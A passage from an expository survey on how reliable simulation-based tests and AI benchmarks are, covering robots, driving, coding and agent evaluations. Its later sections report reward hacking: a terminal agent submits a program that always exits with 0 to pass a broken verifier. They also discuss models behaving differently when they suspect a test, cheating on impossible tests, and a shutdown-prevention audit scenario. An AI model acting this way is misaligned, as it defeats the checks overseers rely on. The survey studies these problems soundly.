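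The recall depends heavily on how the researchers chose the 60 perturbations. When the simulated robot stayed on the track, the real one still left it in 28 of 59 comparisons, or 47%. If only 10 of 100 perturbations failed in simulation, then at the same rates 9 or 10 of those would fail in reality, along with about 43 of the 90 that had passed, and recall would fall to 18%. About 70% of the perturbations the search produced failed in simulation, and recall for that mix would be about 82%. Precision would stay at 95% in both cases, as long as the 60 were typical of the rest.

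The comparison also used tracks of different shapes. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter bends. Sohail and colleagues say this difference is why the real robot usually failed sooner. It could also explain many of the 28 missed failures, since a robot that wobbles on a straight has room to recover but may leave the track in a bend. Some of the simulator's apparent errors may therefore result from the easier track.

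Among failures that occurred both in simulation and on the physical robot, those that came early in simulation also tended to come early on the robot, with a correlation of 0.62. Testers with little time on the robot could therefore start with the perturbations that cause failures fastest in simulation.

Tests can have high precision and still be unfair. For example, noise in the camera images can make a real robot fail just as it does a simulated one. These failures are genuine if the robot has to work with a damaged camera. If its requirement assumes clear images, the tests break an environment assumption, however reliably the failures recur.

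### Rendered scenes rebuilt in a real car

Testers can repeat a failure in a system that only interprets images by rebuilding the scene and photographing it, whereas the car and the robot had to be driven again. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) tested models that answer questions about a picture of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt or a baby is on board. Their generator renders the pictures from a 3D model of the car, and a test fails if any answer is wrong.

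The researchers randomly selected 53 rendered scenes from passing and failing tests of a BMW prototype. They rebuilt the scenes in a real car with three people, a baby doll and objects such as a suitcase and a cola can. The rebuilding took up to six hours. Three other people confirmed that every photograph showed the same scene as its rendered version. The researchers then ran the prototype on each picture three times and used its most frequent answer to each question.

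The prototype's answers for the rendered and real pictures were either both right or both wrong in 89% of cases. For the driver's gender, emotion and phone, only 2% of the results differed. It had more trouble with luggage partly hidden behind the front seats and with a black seat belt on a black shirt.

The 89% combines answers that were right in both the rendered pictures and the photographs with answers that were wrong in both, so it is neither a precision nor a recall. If the prototype got 6 of 100 answers wrong in the rendered pictures and 5 different ones wrong in the photographs, the results would agree in 89 cases even though none of the simulated errors recurred. The simulated errors may actually have recurred much more often than this, but a tester needs the separate counts to know how many simulated failures are spurious.

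The 89% figure also refers to single answers, but a test fails if any one of about 12 answers is wrong. If each answer had an independent 89% chance of agreeing, all 12 would agree in about 25% of scenes. Disagreements probably cluster in difficult scenes, so the true share should be higher.

Some of the disagreement may come from the prototype itself rather than from rendering. It was only a little over 90% consistent when it saw the same picture repeatedly, although taking the most frequent of three answers should reduce this effect. Sorokin and Friedl also changed the colours and sharpness of the rendered pictures to resemble a photograph, which raised agreement by 2.6%. They suggest that details that are hard to see in reality also became hard to see in the altered pictures.

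### Failures that engineers recognised

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at ANYbotics, a company that makes four-legged inspection robots. The study used *Surrealist*, a test generator that moves and resizes obstacles in a simulator until the robot struggles to reach its goal. One experimental navigation program succeeded in 40.3% of 429 generated tests, and a newer one succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests.

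The company then used the generator for six months, after which eight of its engineers filled in a questionnaire. They rated the tests 4.3 out of 5 on average for realism and relevance, and none had more than slight concerns about the gap between simulation and reality. Engineers also reported that the simulated failures matched ones they had seen on real robots. One wrote, "I never saw a failure case that we did not yet see with Surrealist".

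The eight engineers know the robots well, but their opinions do not measure how many simulated failures recur on real robots. Khatiri and colleagues published no comparison of the same tests in simulation and on a real robot. Only three of the engineers had used the tool themselves, and the other five knew it from presentations and discussions.

The engineer's remark is also about recall, since it concerns real failures that the simulator had already produced. It would still be true of a generator that produced every real failure along with hundreds that no robot would ever show. Even as a statement about recall, it needs some qualification, because field tests of the company's released software had revealed two new types of failure. The team then asked for simulated tests aimed at them.

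The engineers did not treat the simulation results as final either. One would still have retested the failures on a real robot, and another wanted physical tests to catch unforeseen interactions and the limits of the robot's onboard computers. They also pointed out that industrial obstacles are rarely as regular as the simulated boxes and cylinders. Most found the simulated tests very valuable for deciding which physical tests to run first, and some spurious failures are tolerable for that purpose.

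### How rarely studies check physical outcomes

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving tests. In 132 of them, researchers compared simulation with reality directly or in matched pairs, but such a comparison may measure only how similar two camera images are or how closely two cars follow the same path.

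Only 34 of the 235 studies, or 14%, reported a safety outcome. Of these, 26 gave collision rates and 8 gave rates of passing, failing or handing control back to a driver, with some studies giving both. Half of the 26 named no physical equipment. In 50 of the 235 studies, the researchers ran physical experiments and used an entirely real reference for the scene, the sensors and the vehicle's control. Probably fewer compared verdicts for the same test in simulation and in reality. All 235 studies were about the gap between simulation and reality, so physical checks are presumably even rarer in wider research on test generators.

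Lambertenghi and colleagues call for collections of paired tests that report all four outcomes and separate routine scenarios from borderline ones. A method that reduces false alarms may also miss more real failures, so a single agreement score is not enough to choose between methods.

### Why a physical run can also mislead

A single physical run can easily miss a genuine failure. The test in which the car hit the dummy was unsafe in two of its four runs, so a tester who ran it only once would have had an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. The robot study also used only one physical run per perturbation, so the three alarms that did not recur may include failures that a second run would have confirmed.

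More runs take a lot of staff and track time. At GoMentum, about eight people needed half a day to set up a scenario with one junction and one pedestrian, and another half day for around 25 runs. Running each of the roughly 26 unsafe tests from simulation four times would have taken more than four half days on the track.

Physical tests also need safe substitutes for people, and these can cause spurious failures. The dummy at GoMentum moved in a straight line on a programmed platform, while a real pedestrian might step back from a car that creeps forward. In the in-car study, a model that reported no baby when shown the doll would have been marked wrong, even though there was no baby.

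The researchers chose the tests from simulation results, so the share that failed on the track or the robot is not a failure rate for ordinary use. The selection also means that the physical runs would have missed any fault that appears only with the late-starting pedestrians that the track equipment could not easily reproduce.

A physical run can rule out a simulator artefact, such as a reported contact between objects that never touched. But if the scenario is unfair or the requirement is wrong, the system will fail on a real track just as it does in a second simulator.

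When a simulated failure does not recur physically, testers can measure the timing and positions in the physical run and simulate the test again with those values, as Fremont and colleagues did with their recordings. If the system now passes in simulation too, the physical run probably did not reproduce the original test, and the original failure remains unresolved. If the system still fails in repeated simulations but keeps passing in repeated physical runs, testers have much stronger evidence that the simulator is at fault.

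## Audits of benchmarks for robots and language-model agents

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic oracle, and developers usually publish only the share of tasks that their system passes. Spurious failures lower this share and undeserved passes raise it. Readers cannot detect either error from the share alone, and they rarely see the individual failures, which a tester could repeat on a real vehicle or robot. Several groups have therefore tested the simulators and oracles of well-known benchmarks.

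### A false contact in a robot simulator

In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited benchmarks in which a neural-network policy controls a simulated robot. One task in the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 is to put a can into a basket. In one run, the policy LingBot-VA placed the can correctly and let go. In a single 4-millisecond simulation step, the can's speed then rose from 0.2 to 22 metres a second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

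The cause lies in PhysX, the physics engine. It divides the can and the thin basket wall into small pieces and searches for the closest points between them. During the search it forms triangles from the corners of the pieces, and it discards any triangle that it considers too small to be reliable. If ab and ac are two sides of the triangle, in metres, the rule for discarding it is:

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷

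For a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are both 1.8 centimetres, the left-hand side is 0.018⁴, or about 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so the engine discards the triangle. It would keep one whose shorter sides were both 2 centimetres. The limit is therefore far too high for thin-walled objects with pieces of about this size.

After discarding a triangle it needed, the engine stops searching too early and can measure the distance from the wrong side of a piece. It then reports the gap plus the piece's thickness as an overlap. In the run with the can, the two pieces were 21 mm apart, but the engine reported a 27.5 mm overlap. The median false overlap in this task was 21.5 mm. PhysX removes an overlap within one step, which for the median overlap requires a speed of about 5.4 metres a second (21.5 mm ÷ 4 ms).

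A later version of PhysX lowers the limit to 2⁻⁴⁶. Zhou and colleagues recomputed 20 false contacts with this limit, and all of them disappeared, while four real contacts remained.

### From flagged runs to a corrected score

The researchers built a tool to find such events. It records every simulation step, looks for objects that suddenly speed up just after touching something, and then rules out ordinary explanations. An object that has fallen 20 centimetres can reach 2 metres a second through gravity alone, so the tool flags it only if it moves faster than 1.5 times that speed. The tool also ignores objects that the robot moves indirectly, such as bread in a basket that the robot pushes across the floor.

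Five robotics engineers watched 60 clips from the can task without knowing which ones the tool had flagged. They judged 37 of the 40 flagged events physically implausible, and none of the 20 comparison clips, which also showed fast movements. The tool was much less reliable on the benchmarks RoboLab and RoboDojo. One of the researchers reviewed 200 flagged runs, and the results suggest that only 26% of the flags on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo were real artefacts. On those benchmarks, the tool can only select runs for a person to check.

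An artefact may occur in a run without deciding its result, so the researchers tested its effect by replaying the robot's recorded commands exactly. From 0.1 seconds before the artefact to 0.2 seconds after it, they limited the speed at which the physics engine could push the object out of an overlap to 1 metre a second. The same limit had no effect on the results of 133 runs without an artefact. The table covers LingBot-VA's 260 runs on five tasks with thin-walled containers.

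| Original result | Runs | Runs with an artefact | Result changed on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 44 | 40 | 21 |
| Success | 216 | 19 | 10 |

Although 91% of the failures contained an artefact, only 48% of the failures became successes on replay. Some of the original successes were lucky, since a can that flies out of the basket may fall back in. Adding the 21 failures that became successes and subtracting 10 of the original successes raises the score from 83.1% (216 of 260) to 87.3% (227 of 260).

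The recorded commands cannot adapt to what the object does after the change, so the replay may underestimate the effect. In new runs with the lower limit built into the engine, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 89 in the original engine. On 39 other tasks, the repair made almost no difference, with 719 successes in 780 runs compared with 721 in the original engine.

Simulator artefacts also caused the benchmark to discard solvable tests. RoboTwin first runs a scripted demonstration that uses the exact position of every object, and skips any starting arrangement in which the demonstration fails. In the can task, the demonstration had an artefact in 16 of the 22 skipped arrangements, and it succeeded in 13 of those 16 when the researchers limited the speed of separation.

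Some artefacts are harmless. In the LIBERO benchmark, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting arrangements place objects partly inside the floor or a table, but the physics engine pushes the objects out before the policy starts to act. The tested policy succeeded in 96% of runs from these arrangements and 95% of runs from the others.

### Whether the corrections change a ranking

Zhou and colleagues also ran eight models on seven RoboDojo tasks for which results from real robots exist. The tool flagged 416 of the 2,880 simulated runs. After the human review, they estimated how many of the flagged runs were real artefacts and removed that share from the scores. The best model's score rose from 39.7% to 40.6%, the other scores changed by less than a percentage point, and the ranking stayed the same.

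Removing a flagged run is a mild correction, because it is equivalent to assuming that the model would have passed that run at the same rate as its other runs. A robot that had already carried an object to its destination might well have passed more often. But a rough calculation puts the models in the same order even if 30% of each model's flagged runs are counted as successes.

The artefacts also do not explain why simulated and real results differ on RoboDojo. The model X-VLA succeeded in 15.8% of simulated runs but only 3.3% of real ones. Correcting for artefacts raises the simulated figure, which widens the gap.

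On RoboTwin, repairing the engine changed the ranking. The original engine ranked the model HyVLA first of five, although it came fourth on a real robot. The repaired engine's ranking almost exactly matched the real one. This is weak evidence that the repair made the ranking more accurate, because four of the models had similar scores, between 94 and 98 out of 100 in the repaired engine and between 20 and 24 out of 30 on the robot. HyVLA also succeeded in 196 of 200 further runs in the repaired engine. Counting those runs would move it above LingBot-VLA, even though LingBot-VLA did slightly better on the real robot.

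### Testing the oracle of an agent benchmark

Benchmarks for language-model agents need no physics engine, but they still depend on an oracle. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) audited the oracle of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to change orders or bookings in a database. The oracle runs a reference solution and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left. It also searches the agent's replies for required text.

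Chen's audit has five *invariants*, which must hold for every task:

1. Scoring a run must not change the database.
2. Scoring the same run twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state behind.
3. The verdict must not depend on the order in which the oracle scores the runs.
4. If the oracle crashes, it must restore the state and report the error.
5. After a session ends, the environment must still hold the state that the agent left, with no extra actions in the record.

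Three *controls* use attempts for which the right verdict is known:

- An agent that does nothing must fail, and so must one that says the required words without changing the database.
- The reference solution must pass.
- An answer with an accepted alternative spelling must pass.

Chen tested whether these checks could detect a faulty oracle by writing 21 faulty versions and trying each in τ-bench's shop tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial domain. In 57 of the 63 combinations, preliminary tests could distinguish the faulty oracle from the correct one. The checks detected 54 of those 57 and raised no false alarm on the correct oracle. All three misses involved an oracle that hid its own crashes, so no error appeared and the fourth invariant counted as "not applicable".

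A simpler check that scored each run twice and compared only the verdicts, not the state, found none of the 57 defects. The full checks found 54, but Chen built all the faulty oracles, so this is not a detection rate for unknown defects. The full checks also missed a weakness in the original text matching, which accepts a required number inside a longer one. If the correct refund is 54 dollars, a reply of 540 would also match.

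The defect in τ-bench itself is that the oracle resets the database to run the reference solution and never restores the agent's version. The first verdict is unaffected because the oracle has already recorded the agent's result. But if another program calls the oracle later, it evaluates the reference solution's database as if the agent had produced it. Chen's own test program did this, and an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

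Other users had already reported that scoring alters the environment. Chen measured the effect by replaying the recorded tool calls of 4,320 runs on a clean database. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, as 1,244 passes became failures and no failures became passes.

| Agent | Success before correction | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
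| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek's narrow lead before the correction could have been due to chance, and so could the difference between the top two Qwen models afterwards. But the correction left DeepSeek clearly behind both Qwen models. If the error had given every agent the same bonus, correcting it would not have changed the gaps between them.

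These figures show what can happen when someone connects a sound benchmark to a different test program. They do not show that published τ-bench scores are too high, because the benchmark's own program uses the first verdict. Chen could not apply the audit to a second agent benchmark, because an outside program could not reconstruct the reference solution's final state.

### Full reward for a program that always exits with 0

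A reference solution is only useful as a control if it is correct. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from TMax, a collection of more than 14,000 artificial tasks for training command-line agents. The agent had to write a replacement for a program that checks whether a software version meets a condition, such as "at least 1.0.0". Such programs report their result as an exit code, where 0 means success.

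The supplied program was broken and returned 0 for every input, even when the condition was "at least 1.0.0" and the version was 0.9.0. The oracle, which developers of training tasks call the *verifier*, only checked whether the agent's program behaved like the supplied one. After trying a few contradictory inputs, the agent noticed the bug. It then wrote a program that did nothing except exit with 0, and received full reward.

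Testing the reference solution would not have revealed the problem, because the broken program would match itself. Submitting an empty Bash script would have revealed it, because an empty script also exits with 0. Submitting no script would probably have failed for the wrong reason. In training, such a defect distorts the score, and the reward also encourages the agent to look for similar shortcuts.

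Other TMax verifiers rejected correct work. One task required computing (1 − e^−2.99) × 0.7, which is 0.664799 to six decimal places, but the verifier checked for 0.664815. Another verifier rejected a program with correct output because its source code did not contain the text "is_alphabetic". The agent had used "is_ascii_alphabetic", a similar function that fitted the instructions at least as well.

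Yao and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.4 review the whole collection, and it found at least one defect in more than 60% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed 120 of the tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. The two models agreed on 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had called defective, but on only 6 of the 15 it had called sound. The true share of defective tasks may therefore be even higher, though agreement between two models is weaker evidence than running a correct solution and watching it fail.

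### Coding tests that reject correct solutions

Human-written tests have similar problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers remove unfair problems from a larger collection. The system under test receives a description of each problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. The projects' developers wrote the tests for each problem to check one particular fix.

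OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit. It covered the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem that they flagged. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. For a problem in the tool Pylint, they imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions. A solution that used another name failed before the tests had checked what it did.
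- In 18.8%, the tests required extra functions that the description left out. For the mathematics library SymPy, the description covered one bug but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and the audit did not check the other 362 for defects. That percentage corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If nobody could pass those 82 without guessing hidden details, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

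Some systems can pass unfair tests because they have seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. A system that has memorised the original fix may therefore pass a faulty test that another system with an equally good solution fails.

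OpenAI stopped reporting scores on an older coding benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks for closer review. Software agents supervised by researchers classified 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers classified 249 as broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is defective. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak and let incomplete solutions pass.

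The best systems had already passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so these systems must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark, whether through weak tests, good guesses or memory. Removing only the tests that reject correct solutions would leave many of these undeserved passes in the score.

### When one model invents the test for another

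Developers also test how language models behave when they have a chance to deceive a user or break a rule. In Petri, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, a model called the *auditor* receives a short description of a situation. It then holds a long conversation with the model under test, playing the user and making up the replies of any tools. A third model scores the conversation. Anthropic has used automated auditors of this kind to test its Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute built tests with an early version of Petri.

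Like other test generators, an auditor can produce unrealistic scenarios, such as a company with no employees, an inconsistent file system, or a secret document that is implausibly easy to find. The model under audit may then conclude that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a filter for such mistakes. Before each of the auditor's messages reaches the model under test, another model judges whether it is plausible and can send it back for revision. The developers also added concrete details to the situation descriptions. They measured how often models said in their reasoning that they were being tested. For Claude models, this rate typically fell by 37.2% with the filter, 21.7% with the new descriptions and 47.3% with both. These reductions are relative, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 10.5% with both. The figures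 don't include cases where a model suspects a test without mentioning it.

The filter cannot remove everything suspicious. Contradictory tool replies are errors and can be removed, but a test of whether a model misuses confidential data has to give the model access to such data, even if that makes the scene less ordinary.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism by showing a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking it to identify the audit. This method does not rely on the tested model's statements. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong transcript. It would be about 50% if the two were indistinguishable.

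The main experiment used five programming situations in which one test was impossible to pass. The auditor told the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, not to change the tests, so it could make them all pass only by cheating. The win rate was 4.6% when the auditor had to invent the code and tool descriptions, and 32.8% when it could use real ones. The model did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. However, the judge recognised about two thirds of these as audits, so the experiment does not show how the model would behave if it had no reason to be suspicious.

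Real materials helped much less when the situation was unusual. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, real materials alone left the win rate close to zero. A more detailed description of the situation raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding real materials as well raised it to 19.3%.

### How suspicion can bias the result either way

Suppose a model would secretly delete an inconvenient record in 10% of real cases, but never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of the audits, testers will see the deletion in only 5% of them. This bias worries Anthropic most because it makes the model appear safer than it is.

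Suspicion could also make a model look worse. A model asked to send medical records to an obviously invented hospital may treat the request as a game and comply, although it would refuse if the patients seemed real. The unrealistic scenario would then have caused the failure. The Petri experiments do not show how often this happens. Testers cannot excuse every such failure, because models sometimes mistake real situations for tests, and a model that behaves badly when it believes nothing is at stake could then do so in real use. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently labelled some genuine conversations as evaluations, and that it found harmful requests from real users especially suspicious.

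A realism filter with the same bias against harmful requests would remove realistic ones, just as a filter that rejects unfamiliar images can remove images of night driving.

More realism can also reduce the number of failures without making the model any safer. After the changes to Petri, several models took drastic action on their own initiative less often. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was likely because the opportunities to misbehave now came later, among ordinary material, and some models never noticed them. If a model overlooks a confidential file, the run doesn't show how it would have acted had it seen the file. Testers can record whether the model saw the opportunity and count good behaviour only in the runs where it did.

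## From failures found to a failure rate

If 15% of generated tests fail, the system won't necessarily fail 15% of the time in use. Some verdicts may be wrong, and the generated situations are probably harder than those the system will usually encounter. These errors need separate corrections, because correcting the verdicts doesn't make the tests more representative, or vice versa.

### Correcting for wrong verdicts

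An oracle's *sensitivity* is the share of genuine failures that it reports as failures. Its *specificity* is the share of all other tests that it passes. The observed failure rate mixes genuine failures that the oracle caught with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

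true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an oracle with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 reports failures in 20% of tests. The true failure rate is then (0.20 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. In 1,000 tests, the system genuinely fails about 67, and the oracle reports 60 of those. It also reports 140 of the other 933, so 70% of the reported failures are spurious.

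The result depends heavily on the specificity. If testers check 100 passable runs by hand and find that the oracle classified 85 correctly, the 95% interval for the specificity is roughly 0.78 to 0.92.

| Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.78 | −2.9% |
| 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 6.7% |
| 0.90 | 12.5% |
| 0.92 | 14.6% |

A negative rate means the numbers are incompatible, because an oracle with a specificity of 0.78 would report a failure rate of at least 22% even for a flawless system. Sensitivity matters much less here, since raising it from 0.80 to 1.00 only lowers the result from 7.7% to 5.9%.

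*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. Of 225 pregnant participants in a survey, 12 tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. Correcting for misclassification reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About 80% of the variance came from uncertainty in the specificity, because the validation study had only 32 people without HIV.

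A larger survey would not have solved this. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, discuss a Spanish COVID-19 survey of 61,075 people, about 5% of whom tested positive. The test's specificity was somewhere between 96.5% and 100%. With the reported sensitivity of 82.1%, the corrected prevalence is 1.9% if the specificity was 96.5% and 6.1% if it was 100%. Testing more people reduces the uncertainty about the 5%, but not about the specificity.

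Error rates measured on one set of tests may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language models that grade other models' answers. On biology questions, with the same judge, the formula's denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. In this case study, using the judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct both models' scores produced a confident but wrong ranking.

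On one straight road, the share of reported violations that were not the ego vehicle's fault ranged from 19% to 85%, depending on the test generator. An oracle's specificity measured on random tests may therefore not hold for tests selected by a search, since the search may have found exactly the situations that the oracle misjudges.

The correction is almost useless for systems that rarely fail. If a system fails once in 10,000 runs and the oracle has a specificity of 99.9%, the oracle will raise about ten false alarms for every genuine failure. Examining all eleven flagged runs by hand is better than subtracting an estimate of the number of false alarms.

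### Weighting tests by how often they happen

The other correction concerns the choice of tests. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x under the operational distribution, and q(x) the probability that the generator tests it. Let fail(x) be 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 if it passes. The failure rate in use is then:

failure rate = Σ p(x) × fail(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × fail(x)

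The right-hand side is an average over the generator's tests, with each failure weighted by p(x) ÷ q(x). This is called *importance weighting*. A situation that the generator tests 500 times as often as it occurs in reality gets a weight of 1/500.

Suppose sudden cut-ins make up 0.1% of real driving situations and the system fails in 30% of them. Ordinary driving makes up the other 99.9%, and the system fails in 0.1% of those situations. A tester runs 5,000 tests of each kind.

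| | Cut-ins | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures | 1,500 | 5 |
| Weight | 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 | 0.999 ÷ 0.5 = 1.998 |
| Weighted failures | 3.0 | 10.0 |

The raw failure rate is 1,505 ÷ 10,000, or about 15%. The weighted rate is 13 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.13%, so the raw figure overstates the failure rate more than a hundredfold, even though every verdict is correct.

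Ordinary driving accounts for only 5 of the 1,505 observed failures but, after weighting, about 77% of the failures in use. The estimated failure rate therefore depends mostly on those five. By chance there could easily have been two or nine, which would have given a rate of 0.07% or 0.21%. Drawing 10,000 tests at random from real traffic would have given a slightly more precise estimate, with a standard error of 0.036 percentage points instead of 0.045. Concentrating on cut-ins helps show why the system fails in them, but it is inefficient for measuring this system's overall failure rate.

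The real shares are uncertain too. If cut-ins made up 1% of situations instead of 0.1%, the failure rate would be 0.40%. The tested cut-ins must also be as varied as real ones. If a generator picks only the closest cut-ins, the results also need to be weighted within that group.

### What happens to impossible scenes

With a perfect model of real traffic, importance weighting would automatically remove spurious failures caused by physically impossible motion. For example, a car has zero probability of jumping 3 metres sideways in an instant, so a collision caused by such a jump would get zero weight and add nothing to the failure rate.

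Real traffic models are imperfect. If the model in the example gives such jumps a probability of 0.05%, and every driving system crashes when one happens, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.13% to 0.18%. Running more tests will not reveal the mistake, because the estimate will converge on 0.18%. A generator that searches for likely failures will also use many of its tests on the jumps.

The opposite mistake, leaving out an event that can happen, is harder to notice. If the model gives no probability to a lorry losing its load, the generator never tests that event, and reweighting the observed failures cannot account for the ones it would cause.

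### Rare-event simulation

*Rare-event simulation* estimates small probabilities by deliberately simulating unlikely events. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a complete driving system on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove the five other cars. The method gradually changed the cars' starting positions, speeds and driving styles to make dangerous events more common, then weighted the results to correct for this change.

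Here a dangerous event meant that the time to collision fell below a threshold. For the rarest threshold, 0.14 seconds, the researchers obtained these estimates:

| Method | Simulations | Dangerous events per million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 |
| Ordinary sampling | 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |

The smaller ordinary sample contained two such events. Importance sampling reduced the standard error by about a third. Ordinary sampling would have needed 2.5 times as many simulations to match that. The 100,000 simulations do not include those used to train the sampler. Across the experiments, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling.

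O'Kelly and colleagues deliberately avoided assigning blame because they consider fault too subjective to specify in full. They count every dangerous event, weighted by its probability, so the total includes unavoidable crashes. This makes sense for an accident rate, particularly one to be compared with that of human drivers, whose statistics also include crashes that other people caused. But engineers cannot tell from this rate how many of the accidents they could prevent by repairing the system.

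Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) estimated in a follow-up, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the driver-assistance system OpenPilot failed about once in 10,000 simulations. Each simulation lasted ten seconds at about 20 metres a second, so that is about one failure in 1,250 miles. But all the driving took place in one simulated motorway scene with five other cars. The simulator also had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot used at the time and which might have prevented some of the crashes. Norden and colleagues point out that their estimate is unbiased only with respect to the simulated world, and that no search algorithm can make up for unrealistic images or drivers.

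### The driving intelligence test

The *driving intelligence test*, from *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, applies importance weighting to whole journeys. The researchers tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in a simulation of the Mcity test site's roads, among cars that mostly drive normally but occasionally overlook a vehicle, a traffic light or a sign.

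At each moment, the program looks for the car most likely to cause a crash. For every manoeuvre open to a car, it multiplies the manoeuvre's natural probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to a collision with the ego vehicle. This estimate comes from a surrogate, a model of a human driver that stands in for the driving software. The program then makes the selected car's dangerous manoeuvres up to 3,000 times more likely, with a maximum probability of 10% at junctions and 1% elsewhere. The other cars continue to drive naturally.

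Suppose the selected car has a natural probability of 1 in 100,000 of running a red light at that moment, and the program raises this to 3%. If the car runs the light, the weight for that step is 1/3,000. If it stops, the weight is 0.99999 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. The weight of a lap is the product of the weights of its steps, so a crash after this one altered manoeuvre counts as roughly 1/3,000 of a crash.

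After about 3,500 laps, the researchers estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash 3.00 times per million miles, about a thousandth as often.

They describe the method as unbiased, which requires, among other things, that the generator still test every situation in which the system could fail. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried an earlier version of the method with a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car under test. The surrogate was safe in some situations in which the car would have crashed, so the generator rarely tested them, and the estimate did not converge to the crash rate found by ordinary simulation. Mixing a normal, an aggressive and a cautious surrogate in equal parts solved the problem for all three cars they tried. For the car in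 the failed experiment, it also reduced the number of tests needed from 123 million to 4.5 million. However, one of the three surrogates was identical to that car, so the other two cars are better evidence that mixing works.

The same question arises for Autoware, because a model of a human driver may not crash where Autoware does. Autoware's estimated crash rate is high enough to check directly, since 10,000 miles in ordinary simulated traffic should produce about 30 crashes.

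The traffic model also has to be right. In the simulation, human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. But the researchers had adjusted the drivers' error rates to match the Michigan crash data, so the match shows that the adjustment worked but doesn't independently test the model. A model that produces the right number of crashes between human drivers can still be wrong about how people react to an automated car that stops for no reason.

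The estimate covers only part of the driving system. The simulation gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, so no crash could result from a camera missing a pedestrian. The researchers also excluded laps in which the simulation or the driving software behaved abnormally, for example when the car got stuck. Getting stuck can be a genuine failure even without a crash. In one roundabout, it revealed a software error that Autoware's developers then fixed.

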